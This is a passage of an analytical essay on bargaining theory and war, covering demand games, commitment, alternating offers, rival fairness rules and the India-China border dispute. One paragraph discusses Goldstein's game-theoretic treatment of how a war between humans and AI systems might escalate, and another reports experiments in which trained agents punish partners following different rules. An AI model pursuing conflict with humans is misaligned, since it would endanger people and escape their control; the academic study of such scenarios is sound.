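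The figure of 4/9 also depends on what happens to any share that neither side claims. If the two sides split it evenly, two low demands give each side 0.5, which makes the low demand more attractive. Each side then demands 0.55 with probability 1/2, and the chance of war falls to 1/4.

### If war becomes more destructive

A more destructive war does not necessarily make the two sides more likely to ask for less. Suppose a war would destroy two fifths of the pie, so that each side's war payoff is 0.3 and the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. If the demands spread out in proportion to the range, they become 0.4 and 0.6. A demand of 0.6 gives A an average of 0.6 − 0.3*h*, which equals 0.4 when *h* is again 2/3, so the chance of war is still 4/9. War is now twice as destructive, but a successful high demand also gains twice as much over the low one, and the two effects cancel out. Each side ends up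 with 0.4 on average, so the greater destruction leaves both worse off.

But if the demands stay the same, a costlier war makes both sides more cautious. When the two demands are the same distance *s* below and above one half, the probability of the higher one is 2*s* / (*s* + *d*/2). This gives the following results.

| Fraction destroyed (*d*) | The two demands | Chance that each side makes the higher demand | Chance of war |
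|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.49 and 0.51 | 18% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 67% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.41 and 0.59 | 95% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 40% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 67% | 44% |

The danger of war depends on how much of the bargaining range lies between the two demands. A custom that led both sides to ask for about half would remove most of that danger, even if they did not propose exactly the same division. The model takes the two demands as given, so it does not predict whether governments ask for more when war becomes more costly.

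### Binding demands made without knowing the other side's

In the demand game, nobody can take a demand back. Real governments usually can, but one reason A might still go to war over 0.55 rather than settle for 0.45 is that it has bound itself to its demand. In his essay on bargaining, Schelling imagines two people who negotiate by letter in a culture where a certain oath is absolutely binding. The oath takes effect when the writer signs, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives, and by then he may have signed an oath of his own. If he has, each is committed to terms the other cannot accept, and they reach no deal.

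The same essay describes how governments do something similar without oaths. Their representatives make public statements that stir up opinion at home, so that any later concession would look like appeasement. Both sides can do this at once, and each risks committing to more than the other can concede. Schelling notes that sides who fear such a stalemate may agree to negotiate in secret.

A leader cannot always tell in advance whether such a commitment will hold, because the damage from backing down depends partly on whether the public sees a particular step as a retreat. In 1982, the economist Vincent Crawford modeled this uncertainty by assuming that an attempt to commit succeeds only with some probability, *q*. According to Baliga and Sjöström, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen found in 2008 that if an attempt carries a small penalty, both sides will make one, and each will demand the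 most that an uncommitted opponent would accept. War follows when both attempts succeed, which happens with probability *q*².

Baliga and Sjöström develop a version in which the parties already hold some division and keep it if neither commitment succeeds. Suppose A and B hold half each, and each attempt to commit succeeds half the time. A side that commits alone can take 0.6, because the other would rather have 0.4 than fight. An attempt raises A's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.55 if B does not make one, and from 0.45 to 0.475 if B does. As long as an attempt costs less than 0.025, A should therefore make one whatever B does, and so should B. A quarter of the time both succeed, and they fight. Each side can expect at most 0.475, less than the 0.5 it began with.

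Irrevocable commitments are no safer than ones that can fail. Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Disagreement and Authority* (2007) models two negotiators who can both make irrevocable commitments at a low cost. In the only equilibrium that treats them alike, they disagree with high probability. In the other two, one side gets the whole gain from an agreement.

This kind of conflict can become more common when war would do more damage. Suppose each side's cost of making an attempt is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.1, and only that side knows it. With *d* at 0.2, Baliga and Sjöström's formula implies that each side makes an attempt 40 per cent of the time and that war follows 4 per cent of the time. With *d* at 0.4, those figures rise to 67 and 11 per cent. An opponent with more to fear from war will concede more, so each side has more reason to try to force a concession.

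Baliga and Sjöström's historical examples include the Ohio valley in the 1750s, where the French and British governments sent expeditions and built forts. The historian Patrice Higonnet, whom they cite, argued that both governments meant to claim the land rather than start a war. Their forces clashed because of what people on the spot decided, and neither government found a way to back down. The case fits the model well, although each government may also have misjudged what the other would tolerate.

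In these models, fighting does not result from a missing focal point. In the example, A and B already have an equal split to fall back on, and they fight anyway. A focal division could still reduce fighting if it made more ambitious demands harder to commit to. Schelling's army can convince its enemy that it will make a stand at the river, but it would struggle to do the same for a position a few miles beyond. If a commitment to 0.6 succeeded only a tenth of the time, the two sides would fight in only one case in a hundred, even when both attempted it.

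An obvious division seemed to help people agree in an experiment reported in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025). Pairs of people divided €12. In one version, each first committed to a minimum share without knowing the other's. The proposer then made an offer, which the responder accepted or rejected. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. Many pairs of compatible minimums were equilibria, but both sides tended to commit to an equal split, even though committing could not benefit the proposer. After some practice, they almost always reached an agreement.

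The result is encouraging, but it does not show how much the equal split helped the players coordinate, because they always had an obvious division. Chlaß and Miettinen themselves favour explanations based on reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity.

### Would the order of offers settle it?

A sceptic can object that the demand game creates the problem by making both sides state their demands at the same time. If one side instead makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, there is only one predicted outcome, and the two sides don't need a river or round number to coordinate on a division.

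Real negotiators usually exchange several offers, but that alone does not bring the problem back. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two parties take turns making offers and both lose by waiting. Suppose A and B are bargaining in this way over the 0.2 that a war would destroy. Each rejection shrinks this amount by a tenth, and either side can still get 0.4 by fighting. Let *x* be the fraction of the amount left that a proposer can secure. A side that rejects an offer becomes the next proposer and can secure the fraction *x* of an amount nine tenths as large, so it will accept no less than 0.9*x* now. The proposer offers that and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − 0.9*x*, which makes *x* about 0.526.

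If A goes first, it offers B a total of 0.495 and keeps 0.505, and B accepts at once. Powell notes that Rubinstein's game has only one equilibrium in which each side would also act sensibly after any rejection. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* explains that the terms depend on how impatient each side is relative to the other. If A lost only 5 per cent of the gain with each round of waiting, and B still lost 10 per cent, A would get 0.54 by going first.

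The strength of this objection depends on which game a crisis resembles. A single final offer is a reasonable model when one side can act first and leave the other to respond. After the Second World War, for example, the Soviet Union occupied Eastern Europe and could not have withdrawn without a huge loss of prestige, so other governments had to accept the occupation or fight. A negotiator bound by a law that the legislature will not change in time is in a similarly strong position. Alternating offers better describe long talks in which each side hears the other's reply before acting again, delay hurts both, and neither has committed itself to a position. The demand game fits best when each government acts without knowing what the other has decided, such as when both order troops into the same valley.

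Even the games with a single prediction rest on strong assumptions. Rubinstein's game assumes that each side knows how much delay hurts the other. The game with a single offer should always end in a deal, but when Chlaß and Miettinen had people play it, responders often rejected small offers, and these rejections were still costing the players money in the late rounds. Chlaß and Miettinen note that models with commitment also typically predict an agreement if each side knows the exact penalty for backing down and can choose to accept it. Commitment then affects only who gets more.

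Still, the parties have to end up playing one of these games, and they disagree about which. A gets 0.6 by making the final offer and 0.4 by receiving it, a difference of 0.2, which is as much as a war would destroy in total. Both sides therefore have a reason to try to make the final offer, by moving troops first or declaring their terms final. If they do so at the same time, their commitments are again incompatible. Baliga and Sjöström assume that the parties cannot agree beforehand to give up such tactics, because the tactics are themselves part of the bargaining. The objection therefore succeeds where one side clearly moves first or both can respond before they are committed, but it is much weaker elsewhere.

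### Commitment problem or coordination failure?

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, treats missing focal points as a kind of commitment problem. He focuses mainly on how a war between humans and AI systems might escalate, but the classification would apply to any two sides. In his example, each side chooses between restraint, meaning limited war, and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side does best to match what it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same.

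In a commitment problem, as the term is usually used, at least one party would gain by breaking a deal that the other was keeping. Neither side would gain this way in Goldstein's game, where a side that broke the limits while the other respected them would get 0.3 instead of 0.4. Myerson illustrates the difference with two games in which players can be friendly or aggressive. In a prisoners' dilemma, a player with a friendly partner gets 5 by being aggressive and only 3 by being friendly, so nobody can trust a promise of friendship. In his stag hunt, the same player gets 4 by being aggressive and 5 by being friendly, so two players stuck in a hostile relationship could escape it by jointly affirming that they will be friendly.

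Once the parties have agreed on a division inside the bargaining range, they will keep to it without special trust or a court to enforce it, as long as neither side gains an advantage by striking first and the balance of power stays the same. If A and B each hold half, for example, neither would gain by attacking, since a war is worth only 0.4. Their difficulty is settling on the same division in the first place, so it is more accurate to call a war over a missing focal division a coordination failure. It could be called a commitment problem in the loose sense that the parties cannot commit to stop asking for more, but Powell warns that the term explains little if it covers everything that states cannot promise.

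Goldstein's stag hunt and the demand game are different coordination problems, and a policy that helps in one can do harm in the other. In a stag hunt, each side turns aggressive because it fears the other, so reassurance helps and a show of force makes matters worse. In the demand game, a side that expects its opponent to stand firm does better by asking for less, so a show of firmness may win a concession, while reassurance may invite a larger demand.

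Powell doubts that coordination failures explain much. In a footnote, he credits Fearon with suggesting that they might be a separate answer to the puzzle of war. He replies that a violent equilibrium is at best a weak explanation when a peaceful one would be better for everybody, unless a convincing theory explains why the parties end up in the violent one. Myerson, by contrast, thinks that economists who rule out such equilibria on principle will miss real social problems, because one person acting alone cannot change what everyone expects.

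Powell's objection is stronger against the stag hunt, where both sides agree about which outcome is best. In the demand game, both sides prefer any exact division between 0.45 and 0.55 to the mixed equilibrium, but they disagree about which division to choose, so there is no single better outcome for them to move to. The absence of a focal division also supplies part of the theory Powell asks for, because it indicates when coordination is likely to fail. It does not predict what the two sides will then demand, and the chance of war depends heavily on those demands.

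A missing focal division is almost the opposite of indivisibility, because the parties have too many ways to share the good rather than too few. Sacred places are a common example of indivisible goods, and Ron Hassner argued that rivals for them will accept nothing less than complete control. Powell argues that a deal exists even then, treating war as a lottery that also inflicts losses on both sides. If A would win the whole territory with probability 0.5, the two sides could toss a coin for it instead. Each would then have an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.4 from fighting. But the loser of the toss would hold nothing and could still expect 0.4 from fighting, so it would have no reason to accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a trial only if it is binding.

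A coin toss works better when the land is divisible. A and B could toss to decide who gets 0.55 and who gets 0.45, and the loser would accept 0.45 because it is still more than it could expect from a war. They would first have to agree on which two divisions to toss for and on what odds, and each side would prefer terms that favoured it. Baliga and Sjöström note that pride may also prevent a toss. Even so, it is a problem for the theory that a war caused only by the lack of an obvious division would require both sides to overlook or reject a fairly simple way of choosing one.

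### When the obvious division is out of range

Even a long-standing focal division can stop preventing war when the balance of power changes. Suppose A and B have long held half each, and A's chance of winning a war then falls from 0.5 to 0.3. With *d* still at 0.2, A's war payoff is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and B's is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Both sides will now accept a peaceful division only if A's share is between 0.24 and 0.44. An equal split would leave B with 0.5, so B would rather fight, even though half may still be the first division that comes to mind for both sides.

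A less equal division can last longer. The table compares an equal split with a river that would give A 0.42 of the territory.

| A's chance of winning | Shares for A that both accept | Equal split (A gets 0.50) | River (A gets 0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 0.4 | 0.32 to 0.52 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 0.3 | 0.24 to 0.44 | B prefers war | Acceptable |
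| 0.2 | 0.16 to 0.36 | B prefers war | B prefers war |

When a war would destroy a fifth of the pie, both sides will accept an equal split as long as neither side's chance of winning is above 0.625. This limit rises as war becomes more destructive. If B's chance of winning is 0.7, it will settle for half only if a war would destroy at least two sevenths of the pie. A more destructive war also widens the range of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, and a wider range is more likely to contain a river, an old boundary or a round number. This may reduce the risk of war in a way that the 4/9 calculation leaves out.

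In this case, the shift in power has already happened, and both sides would accept many of the possible new divisions. But they have lost the one they used to expect and may not have another to replace it. This differs from the commitment problem in which a declining side fights early, before power shifts.

Baliga and Sjöström show that both sides always prefer peace to war if each gets a share equal to its chance of winning, which here means 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. But a chance of winning can't be seen on a map, as a river can, and the two sides may estimate it differently. B may also think it obvious that shares should be proportional to strength, while A thinks it just as obvious that they should be equal.

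## When each side has its own obvious division

Two parties can also lack a shared focal point when there are many obvious divisions. If equal shares seem natural to A and shares in proportion to strength seem natural to B, each may assume that the other sees the same division and may take the other's demand for greed. This can easily happen because thoughtful people have defended rival rules of fairness that divide the same thing differently.

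### Four fair ways to divide one thing

Suppose A and B have one unit of something to divide, and both get nothing if they cannot agree. A's share is *x* and B's is 1 − *x*. Each side's utility measures how much it values its share. B's utility equals its share, 1 − *x*. A's utility is √*x*, so A gains less utility from each further increase in its share. A quarter of the unit is worth half as much to A as the whole.

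One rule is to maximize total utility, which gives A a quarter. Up to that point, moving a little from B to A adds more to A's utility than it takes from B's, and after it the reverse is true. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying the two sides' gains from an agreement and choosing the division with the largest product. Here the product is √*x* × (1 − *x*), which is largest when A gets a third. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each side should get the same fraction of the most utility it could get. The whole unit is worth 1 to either side, so their rule requires √*x* = 1 − *x* and gives A about 0.38. The two sides could also ignore utility and take half each.

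| Rule | A's share | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total utility | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Equal split | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The rules give different divisions because A and B value the unit differently. If B's utility were also the square root of its share, all four rules would give each side half.

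Both sides would prefer any row of the table to no deal, but they can easily end up without one. If A demands half because equal shares seem fair, and B demands three quarters because that maximises total utility, their demands add up to 1.25. This can happen even when the two rules give similar divisions. If A follows Kalai and Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, their demands exceed the whole by only about 0.05, but in a demand game they still get nothing. If instead A wants to maximise total utility and B wants equal shares, A asks for a quarter and B for half, and they lose only the quarter that neither claims.

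Critics can object to every one of these rules. Utility has no natural scale, so doubling all of A's numbers would not change A's choices, but it would make the first rule give A the whole unit instead of a quarter. The rules of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky avoid this problem but have others. For example, if a law prevented A from having more than half, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would cut A's share from 0.38 to 0.27, although no rule in the table would have given A more than half.

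Under Nash's rule, a new opportunity can leave someone worse off. Suppose sides A and B can choose one of three outcomes or draw lots among them. The first is worth 1 to A and 0 to B, the second is worth 0.75 to each, and the third is worth 0 to A and 1 to B. Nash's rule selects the second. If they discover a fourth outcome, worth 1 to A and 0.7 to B, the rule selects that one instead, and B ends up with less than before. An equal split has none of these defects, but only because it ignores what the shares are worth to each side.

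More calculation would not settle the matter, because both sides would get the same numbers for all four shares. They disagree about which defect is worst, and each has a stake in the answer, since A gains and B loses with each step down the table. Choosing a rule is therefore another bargaining problem with the same conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down." The article says that reasonable parties might discuss the principles behind the rules and find one they can both accept, but that this is not guaranteed.

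People may find some rules more natural than others, which would help the sides agree. In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), participants tended to prefer the compromise with the largest product to the one with the largest total when the two differed. But what seems fair varies between societies. In a study of the ultimatum game by Joseph Henrich and his colleagues, cited by the Center on Long-Term Risk, average offers usually ranged from 42 to 48 per cent among Western students, and from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies.

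### Learning agents with different rules

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues tested what happens when two computer agents have learned different rules. They had in mind companies that train negotiating systems separately and then let them meet. They use "normative disagreement" to mean a difference over which principle should select one of several mutually beneficial outcomes.

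In their simplest game, two agents repeatedly choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other 1. If both choose S, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Three reasonable rules lead to different choices here. Maximizing the total payoff leads to B, and equalizing the payoffs leads to S. Maximizing the product of the average payoffs leads to tossing a fair coin to decide whether both play B or both play S, which gives averages of 3 and 1.5.

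Stastny and colleagues trained agents in pairs and then matched agents from separate training runs. In games like the prisoners' dilemma, which have one obvious way to cooperate, the newly matched agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse if they had learned the same rule and much worse if they had learned different ones.

A more elaborate game showed how such a disagreement can turn into a fight. Two agents moved around a grid and collected coins. Both agents had to arrive together to collect some coins, while others were for one agent alone. Always taking the shared coins produced the largest total but favoured one agent, so a rule that penalised inequality let the other take some of its own coins as compensation. An agent trained to maximise the total sometimes treated this as cheating and punished the other agent.

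The researchers scored each pairing on a scale where 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two rules. Pairs with the same rule scored 0.82 or 0.95. Pairs with different rules scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when the rules were swapped between the sides. A likely reason is that, as in the numerical example, a mismatch leads to incompatible demands only if each side holds the rule that favours itself.

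Their remedy was an agent that accepts more than one rule. Before punishing its partner, it checks whether the partner is following another acceptable rule. If so, it chooses again which rule to follow. Making one agent in the worst pairing flexible in this way raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69. But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn one's rule. Anyone who trains an agent therefore has a reason to make it stubborn, and if both sides do so, the original problem returns.

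These were small neural networks that knew each other's rewards exactly. Later experiments have used language models, which can discuss what is fair. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), agents with different ethical frameworks negotiated over an allocation and did not fully converge. An agent without an assigned framework still seemed to lean towards one that gives priority to the worst off. *Sharing the Road* (2026) had language models bargain over road space on behalf of self-driving and human-driven vehicles. When only one side aimed for fairness, the result depended on which side it was, much as in the game with coins.

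Other evidence suggests that language models may disagree with each other less than people do. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) repeated an experiment in which groups discuss principles of justice and try to choose one. Of 33 groups of AI agents, 29 chose the same principle, compared with 23 of 34 human groups. But agents working in Spanish began with more varied views than those working in English or Mandarin, and kept more of that variety. Models that agree with each other may still disagree with people. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), models and people ranked notions of fairness in the same order, but when a share met only a relaxed standard, people accepted it about half the time, while the most advanced reasoning models almost never did.

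### A Himalayan frontier with several borders

Governments can also disagree about which division is the natural one. India and China dispute two large areas about 1,000 kilometres apart. In the west, China holds Aksai Chin, a high and almost empty plateau of about 38,000 square kilometres that India claims as part of Ladakh. In the east, India holds about 90,000 square kilometres, now the state of Arunachal Pradesh, which China claims as southern Tibet.

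British officials left behind at least three possible borders in the west. W. H. Johnson surveyed Aksai Chin in 1865, and in 1897 the head of British military intelligence, John Ardagh, proposed a border that put the area inside India as a defence against Russia. In 1899, Britain offered China a more modest line, which broadly followed the watershed between the Indus and the rivers of the Tarim basin, but China never replied. A third possible border ran along the Karakoram mountains. British preferences changed with the government's view of its strategic interests, so there was no single historical border. According to Deshingkar, in *The Nehru Years Revisited*, India's own map of 1950 described the western boundary as "undefined."

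The east had one prominent candidate, the McMahon Line, which British and Tibetan representatives agreed on in 1914. China rejected it, arguing that Tibet had no authority to sign. But Zhou Enlai, China's premier, repeatedly suggested that he could accept it. In January 1959 he wrote to India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that China would take a "more or less realistic attitude" to the line, as Frontline's *Facts of history* (2003) recounts. That November he proposed that both armies withdraw 20 kilometres from the McMahon Line in the east and from the line between the areas each side actually held in the west. A CIA study of the dispute found a further hint in his letter of 17 December that China would give up its claim south of the McMahon Line if India gave up its claim to Aksai Chin.

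Zhou made the case in person when he visited Delhi in April 1960. He asked India to take the same attitude to the west as China was taking to the east. According to FORCE's *How inexperience and inflexibility stalled India-China border resolution during Nehru-Zhou summit*, he also cited as a precedent the border agreement China had just reached with Burma, where the McMahon Line continued. He thought the same approach should work with India. He made no formal offer, but his hints and comparisons implied that each country would keep what it held.

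Nehru refused. One of his objections was that nobody could say what each country held. When Zhou asked him to respect the status quo, he replied, "The question is what is the status quo?" According to Rediff's *When Nehru rebuffed China's demand for Ladakh*, Zhou insisted that China had always controlled the area it claimed in the west. Indian officials answered that Chinese forces had moved westward over the previous year and still did not control all of it. Accepting the status quo of 1960 would therefore have rewarded the advance.

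Both armies went on moving into the disputed areas. Baliga and Sjöström quote the political scientist Steven Hoffmann, who thought that incidents were bound to occur because the two countries had never jointly defined the border. The clashes grew into a war that began on 20 October 1962 and lasted a month. China won easily. By their own counts, China had 722 soldiers killed and India had 1,383. During a lull in the fighting, Zhou again suggested the McMahon Line in the east and China's claimed line in the west. ThePrint reports that Nehru told President Kennedy that China's proposals amounted to "a demand for surrender." Chinese forces then withdrew in the east and kept Aksai Chin. The war left the two countries with roughly the division that Zhou had suggested before the fighting, although neither has accepted that division as a border.

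India and China call the line between their forces the Line of Actual Control, and in 1993 they agreed to keep the peace along it. They still disagree about where it runs. In June 2020 soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan Valley in Ladakh, and at least 20 Indians and four Chinese died. That September, China declared that it would abide by the line in Zhou's letter of November 1959. The Indian analyst Maroof Raza took this as another hint at an exchange of claims.

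A patrolling agreement in October 2024 eased the crisis in Ladakh, and Pasricha's *India says China has scaled back troop numbers along their border* (2026) reports that China has since reduced its forces near the border. But a new confrontation began in the east in late July 2026. According to The Indian Express' *India-China LAC face-off*, Chinese troops pitched tents within 6 to 7 kilometres of where India believes the line runs. Commanders met in September and November. On 26 November, Outlook India's *China Says India Border 'Generally Stable'* (2026) reported that China considered the border calm but still did not recognise Arunachal Pradesh as Indian.

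### Was a focal division missing, or did India refuse one?

The exchange that Zhou suggested had many of the features that make a division obvious. It was simple, it required neither side to give up land it held, and a settlement with a neighbour supplied a precedent. Nehru evidently recognised this. In the autumn of 1959, according to another CIA study, he seemed to be preparing the Indian public to give up Aksai Chin in return for the east. Frontline's *A failure ordained* argues that in 1960 he could have conceded Aksai Chin and asked for Changchenmo, a nearby valley, in exchange, but was no longer in the mood to negotiate. On this view, an obvious division was available and India turned it down.

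A division that stands out to both sides, however, is a focal point only if each also expects the other to settle on it. The two governments started from different ideas of what they were dividing. For Zhou, the whole frontier was open to negotiation, so recognising India's position in the east was a concession that deserved one in return. India believed the east was already its own, so the exchange would have meant giving up a claim only to gain recognition of what it already had. Each government could sincerely regard its own position as a reasonable compromise. In Schelling's tax problem, by comparison, the parties knew which sum they were dividing.

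The exchange was also much less precise than a river. In the east, "keep what you hold" meant a line on a map, even if nobody had marked it on the ground. In the west it meant wherever the soldiers were, which both sides could change by moving them. A principle like this can encourage the advances it is supposed to prevent, because a country expects to keep the land it occupies before the settlement.

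Other explanations of the war do not depend on focal points. Tibetans rose against Chinese rule in March 1959, and their leader, the Dalai Lama, fled to India. Deshingkar writes that Nehru viewed Tibet as a buffer state, as the British had. Nehru also distinguished between full sovereignty over Tibet and suzerainty, a looser form of control, and this only made the Chinese suspicious. China had also built a road across Aksai Chin linking Tibet with Xinjiang, so it had a military reason to keep the plateau. Tibet helps explain why relations became so hostile, but it explains less well why the two sides failed to agree, since Zhou's clearest hints came after the uprising.

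Domestic politics better explains India's refusal. Some leaders of Nehru's Congress party opposed the exchange in 1959. According to the CIA study, Aksai Chin had little strategic value for India, which by then held on to the claim mainly for prestige. If Nehru would have lost his authority by accepting the exchange, it may have fallen outside the range of deals he could accept, even though it would have been better for India than a lost war. In China, Mao Zedong rejected a more conciliatory foreign policy that some of his senior officials favoured in the early 1960s, which made further Chinese compromise less likely.

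Each government also misjudged or mistrusted the other. *The Nehru-Zhou Enlai Summit of 1960* attributes India's position to fear of China's territorial ambitions and awareness of its own weakness. A weak country may refuse a tolerable deal if it expects the stronger one to demand more later, so this was a commitment problem like Finland's in 1939. The Hindu's *Crossing the point of no return* (2012) reports that Chinese officials concluded after the summit that Nehru did not want a settlement. That belief gave them little reason to make further offers.

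Military advantage may explain why China chose to fight. It had about 80,000 troops to India's 22,000 and could expect to win. But if China had wanted as much land as its army could take, it probably would not have withdrawn in the east after winning there. The withdrawal makes more sense if China wanted to stop India's advances and impose the division it had already proposed.

On this evidence, the lack of a shared division does little to explain the decision to go to war in 1962, but it better explains the clashes that led up to it. Both governments knew of a simple settlement, and it failed more because of domestic politics and mistrust than because they lacked a shared division. But the soldiers on the frontier had no line that both sides recognised, so a patrol that one government considered to be on its own side was trespassing according to the other.

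The same problem has persisted since 1962, although it may not explain every incident. According to Voice of Vienna's *Face Offs on the Himalayan Frontier Test Modi's China Policy*, Praveen Donthi of the International Crisis Group suggested that the confrontations of 2026 might be a Chinese pressure tactic. He added that stand-offs are hard to prevent on an unmarked border.

How the two countries organise their talks may also affect which division seems obvious. After a meeting in August 2026, both sides said they wanted a "package solution," according to Xinhua's *China, India hold special representatives talks on boundary question in Beijing* (2026). *Sino-Indian transactions of territory and trade* (Bhat, 2026) summarises the views of critics who complain that the current approach starts with the easier middle sectors and leaves the east and west unresolved. An exchange of claims stands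 out only when negotiators consider both ends of the frontier together, because settling either end alone would bring one country only a loss.

### When leaders argue themselves out of a compromise

The political scientist Stacie Goddard's *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy* suggests why leaders might be unable to accept a division that they can plainly see. She argues that territory becomes indivisible because of how leaders justify their claims to it. A leader might appeal to history, religion, law or a people's right to govern itself, and will usually choose whatever seems likely to help in the negotiations. But each justification appeals to some groups and alienates others. One that appeals to groups on both sides can help each side see the other's claim as legitimate. One that appeals only to the leader's own supporters makes the other side's claim seem illegitimate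 and ties the leader to people who would regard any concession as a betrayal.

Goddard's main example is Ulster in the dispute over Irish self-rule. In her account, nationalist and unionist leaders made it impossible to divide or share Ulster through the arguments they used to win support. She extends the point to places such as Jerusalem and Kashmir. In a passage quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), she calls indivisible territory "a social construct."

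Goddard's leaders resemble Schelling's negotiator, who stirs up opinion at home so that he cannot retreat, but they may rule out a compromise without meaning to. Her theory also differs from the idea of a missing focal division, because the two sides may both see where a border could run. That border becomes politically impossible once their leaders have described the land as sacred or inseparable from the nation.

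In the Himalayas, India and China both now use this kind of language. India calls Arunachal Pradesh an "inalienable and integral part" of the country. China has published its own names for places there since 2017, most recently in April 2026. In August India put 27 official names on its map, including Longju, a village China has controlled since 1959. Each list makes it a little harder to present an exchange of claims as anything but giving up named places.

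Such language does not always prevent a settlement. China argued that an imperial power had imposed the McMahon Line, an objection that applied to Burma as much as to India. Yet China accepted a border with Burma that largely followed the line. Goddard's theory allows for this because it covers the audiences leaders have to satisfy as well as the words they use. So a government's rhetoric alone does not show that it cannot compromise.

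## Old boundaries and law in territorial disputes

China's border with Burma suggests that governments may find it easier to accept a line both already know than a fairer one that nobody has used before. One border cannot show how common this is, so political scientists have compared many borders and disputes.

### New borders along old lines

In *The Making of the Territorial Order*, Carter and Goemans (2011) collected data on new international borders that resulted from secession, partition or the use of force in the twentieth century, and asked whether these borders followed earlier administrative frontiers. Such a frontier could be internal, like a boundary between two provinces of one empire, or external, like a former border between states. The border between Slovenia and Croatia, for example, was an internal boundary of Yugoslavia until 1991.

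Carter and Goemans found that states reused administrative frontiers as new borders, and that two other principles governments may cite do not explain where those borders went. One is that each nation should have its own state, which would put the border between ethnic groups. The other is that a country needs a border it can defend, which would put it along a mountain range or a wide river.

Old boundaries differ a little from the river in Schelling's puzzle, which was the obvious place to stop. Real countries usually have many rivers and ridges, and an official boundary marks one line among them. But many administrative frontiers follow rivers, so geography may have influenced the choice earlier, when an official first divided two provinces.

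According to Carter and Goemans, an old frontier helps with both a short-term bargaining problem and a long-term coordination problem. The two sides must first settle on one of many possible borders. Once they have agreed, police, customs officers, judges and taxpayers all need to know whose rules apply where. If the border is new, they have to learn it, and an honest mistake by a patrol can look like an invasion.

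Borders that followed old frontiers had fewer territorial disputes later on, and the disputes that did arise were much less likely to become militarized. To see how these effects multiply, suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of every 100 new lines led to a dispute and half of those disputes became militarized. If old lines halved both risks, 20 of every 100 would lead to a dispute and a quarter of those would become militarized, so the number of militarized disputes would fall from 20 to 5.

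The lower risk of confrontation that Carter and Goemans found suggests that old frontiers do more than discourage half-hearted claims. If that were their only effect, the remaining disputes would involve the most determined governments and should be unusually violent. But researchers usually count threats and shows of force as militarized confrontations, so the result covers many incidents that fall well short of war.

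### Inheriting colonial boundaries

Under the international legal rule of *uti possidetis*, new states keep old boundaries. The name comes from a Roman legal order that let whoever held a piece of land keep it while a court decided who owned it. In the nineteenth century, the former Spanish colonies in America adapted the phrase to mean that each new republic would inherit the boundaries of the Spanish administrative unit it replaced. South American governments generally used the boundaries as they stood in 1810. The rule also implied that no land between the republics was ownerless, so European powers could not claim any.

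African governments adopted much the same rule in 1964, when the Organisation of African Unity resolved that its members would respect the borders they had at independence. Many of those borders cut through the lands of a single people, and few Africans had had any say in them. But to redraw them, the governments would have had to choose among languages, kingdoms, religions and trade routes, each of which would have produced a different map. Keeping the colonial borders avoided that choice, because there was usually only one in any given place.

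Morocco and Somalia objected to the resolution, and each appealed to a principle that supported a different map. Morocco cited the extent of its territory before colonial rule, and Somalia wanted to unite the Somalis living in neighbouring countries. Morocco and Algeria went to war over land in 1963, and Somalia invaded the Ogaden region of Ethiopia in 1977. These wars fit the idea that a rule prevents fighting only where both sides expect to follow it. They also fit a simpler explanation, that governments with strong reasons to want more land reject rules that stop them from taking it.

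Governments that accept the rule can still disagree about where it puts the border. In South America, the Spanish-speaking republics usually relied on Spain's legal documents, while Brazil preferred to go by actual possession. Where settlers had moved beyond the legal boundary, governments could use the same Latin phrase to support different borders.

Even so, agreeing on the rule can make a dispute smaller. Burkina Faso and Mali both accepted their colonial boundary but disagreed about where it ran. They fought briefly in December 1985, while their case was already before the International Court of Justice. The judges had to work out from decrees, letters and maps where French officials had drawn the line before independence, not which border would be best for the region. The documents did not show where the line ran at a pool at Soum, so the judges divided the pool equally. Both governments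 accepted the judgment in 1986. In the demand game, the chance of war falls steeply as the two demands move closer, so a rule that confines a disagreement to a narrow strip could prevent fighting even if it does not settle the exact border.

A dispute over a narrow strip of land can still lead to a major war. Eritrea became independent from Ethiopia in 1993 within the borders of the former Italian colony. Treaties of 1900, 1902 and 1908 had defined the boundary, but nobody had fully marked it on the ground. In 1998 the two countries began fighting around the small town of Badme, and tens of thousands of people died over the next two years. A commission then applied the colonial treaties and placed Badme in Eritrea, but Ethiopia refused to hand it over and did not accept the ruling in full until 2018. Agreement on the principle of keeping the colonial border was not enough to prevent the war.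 The unmarked border was probably not the only cause, since the governments also had other quarrels, including over trade and currency.

### When the law favours one side

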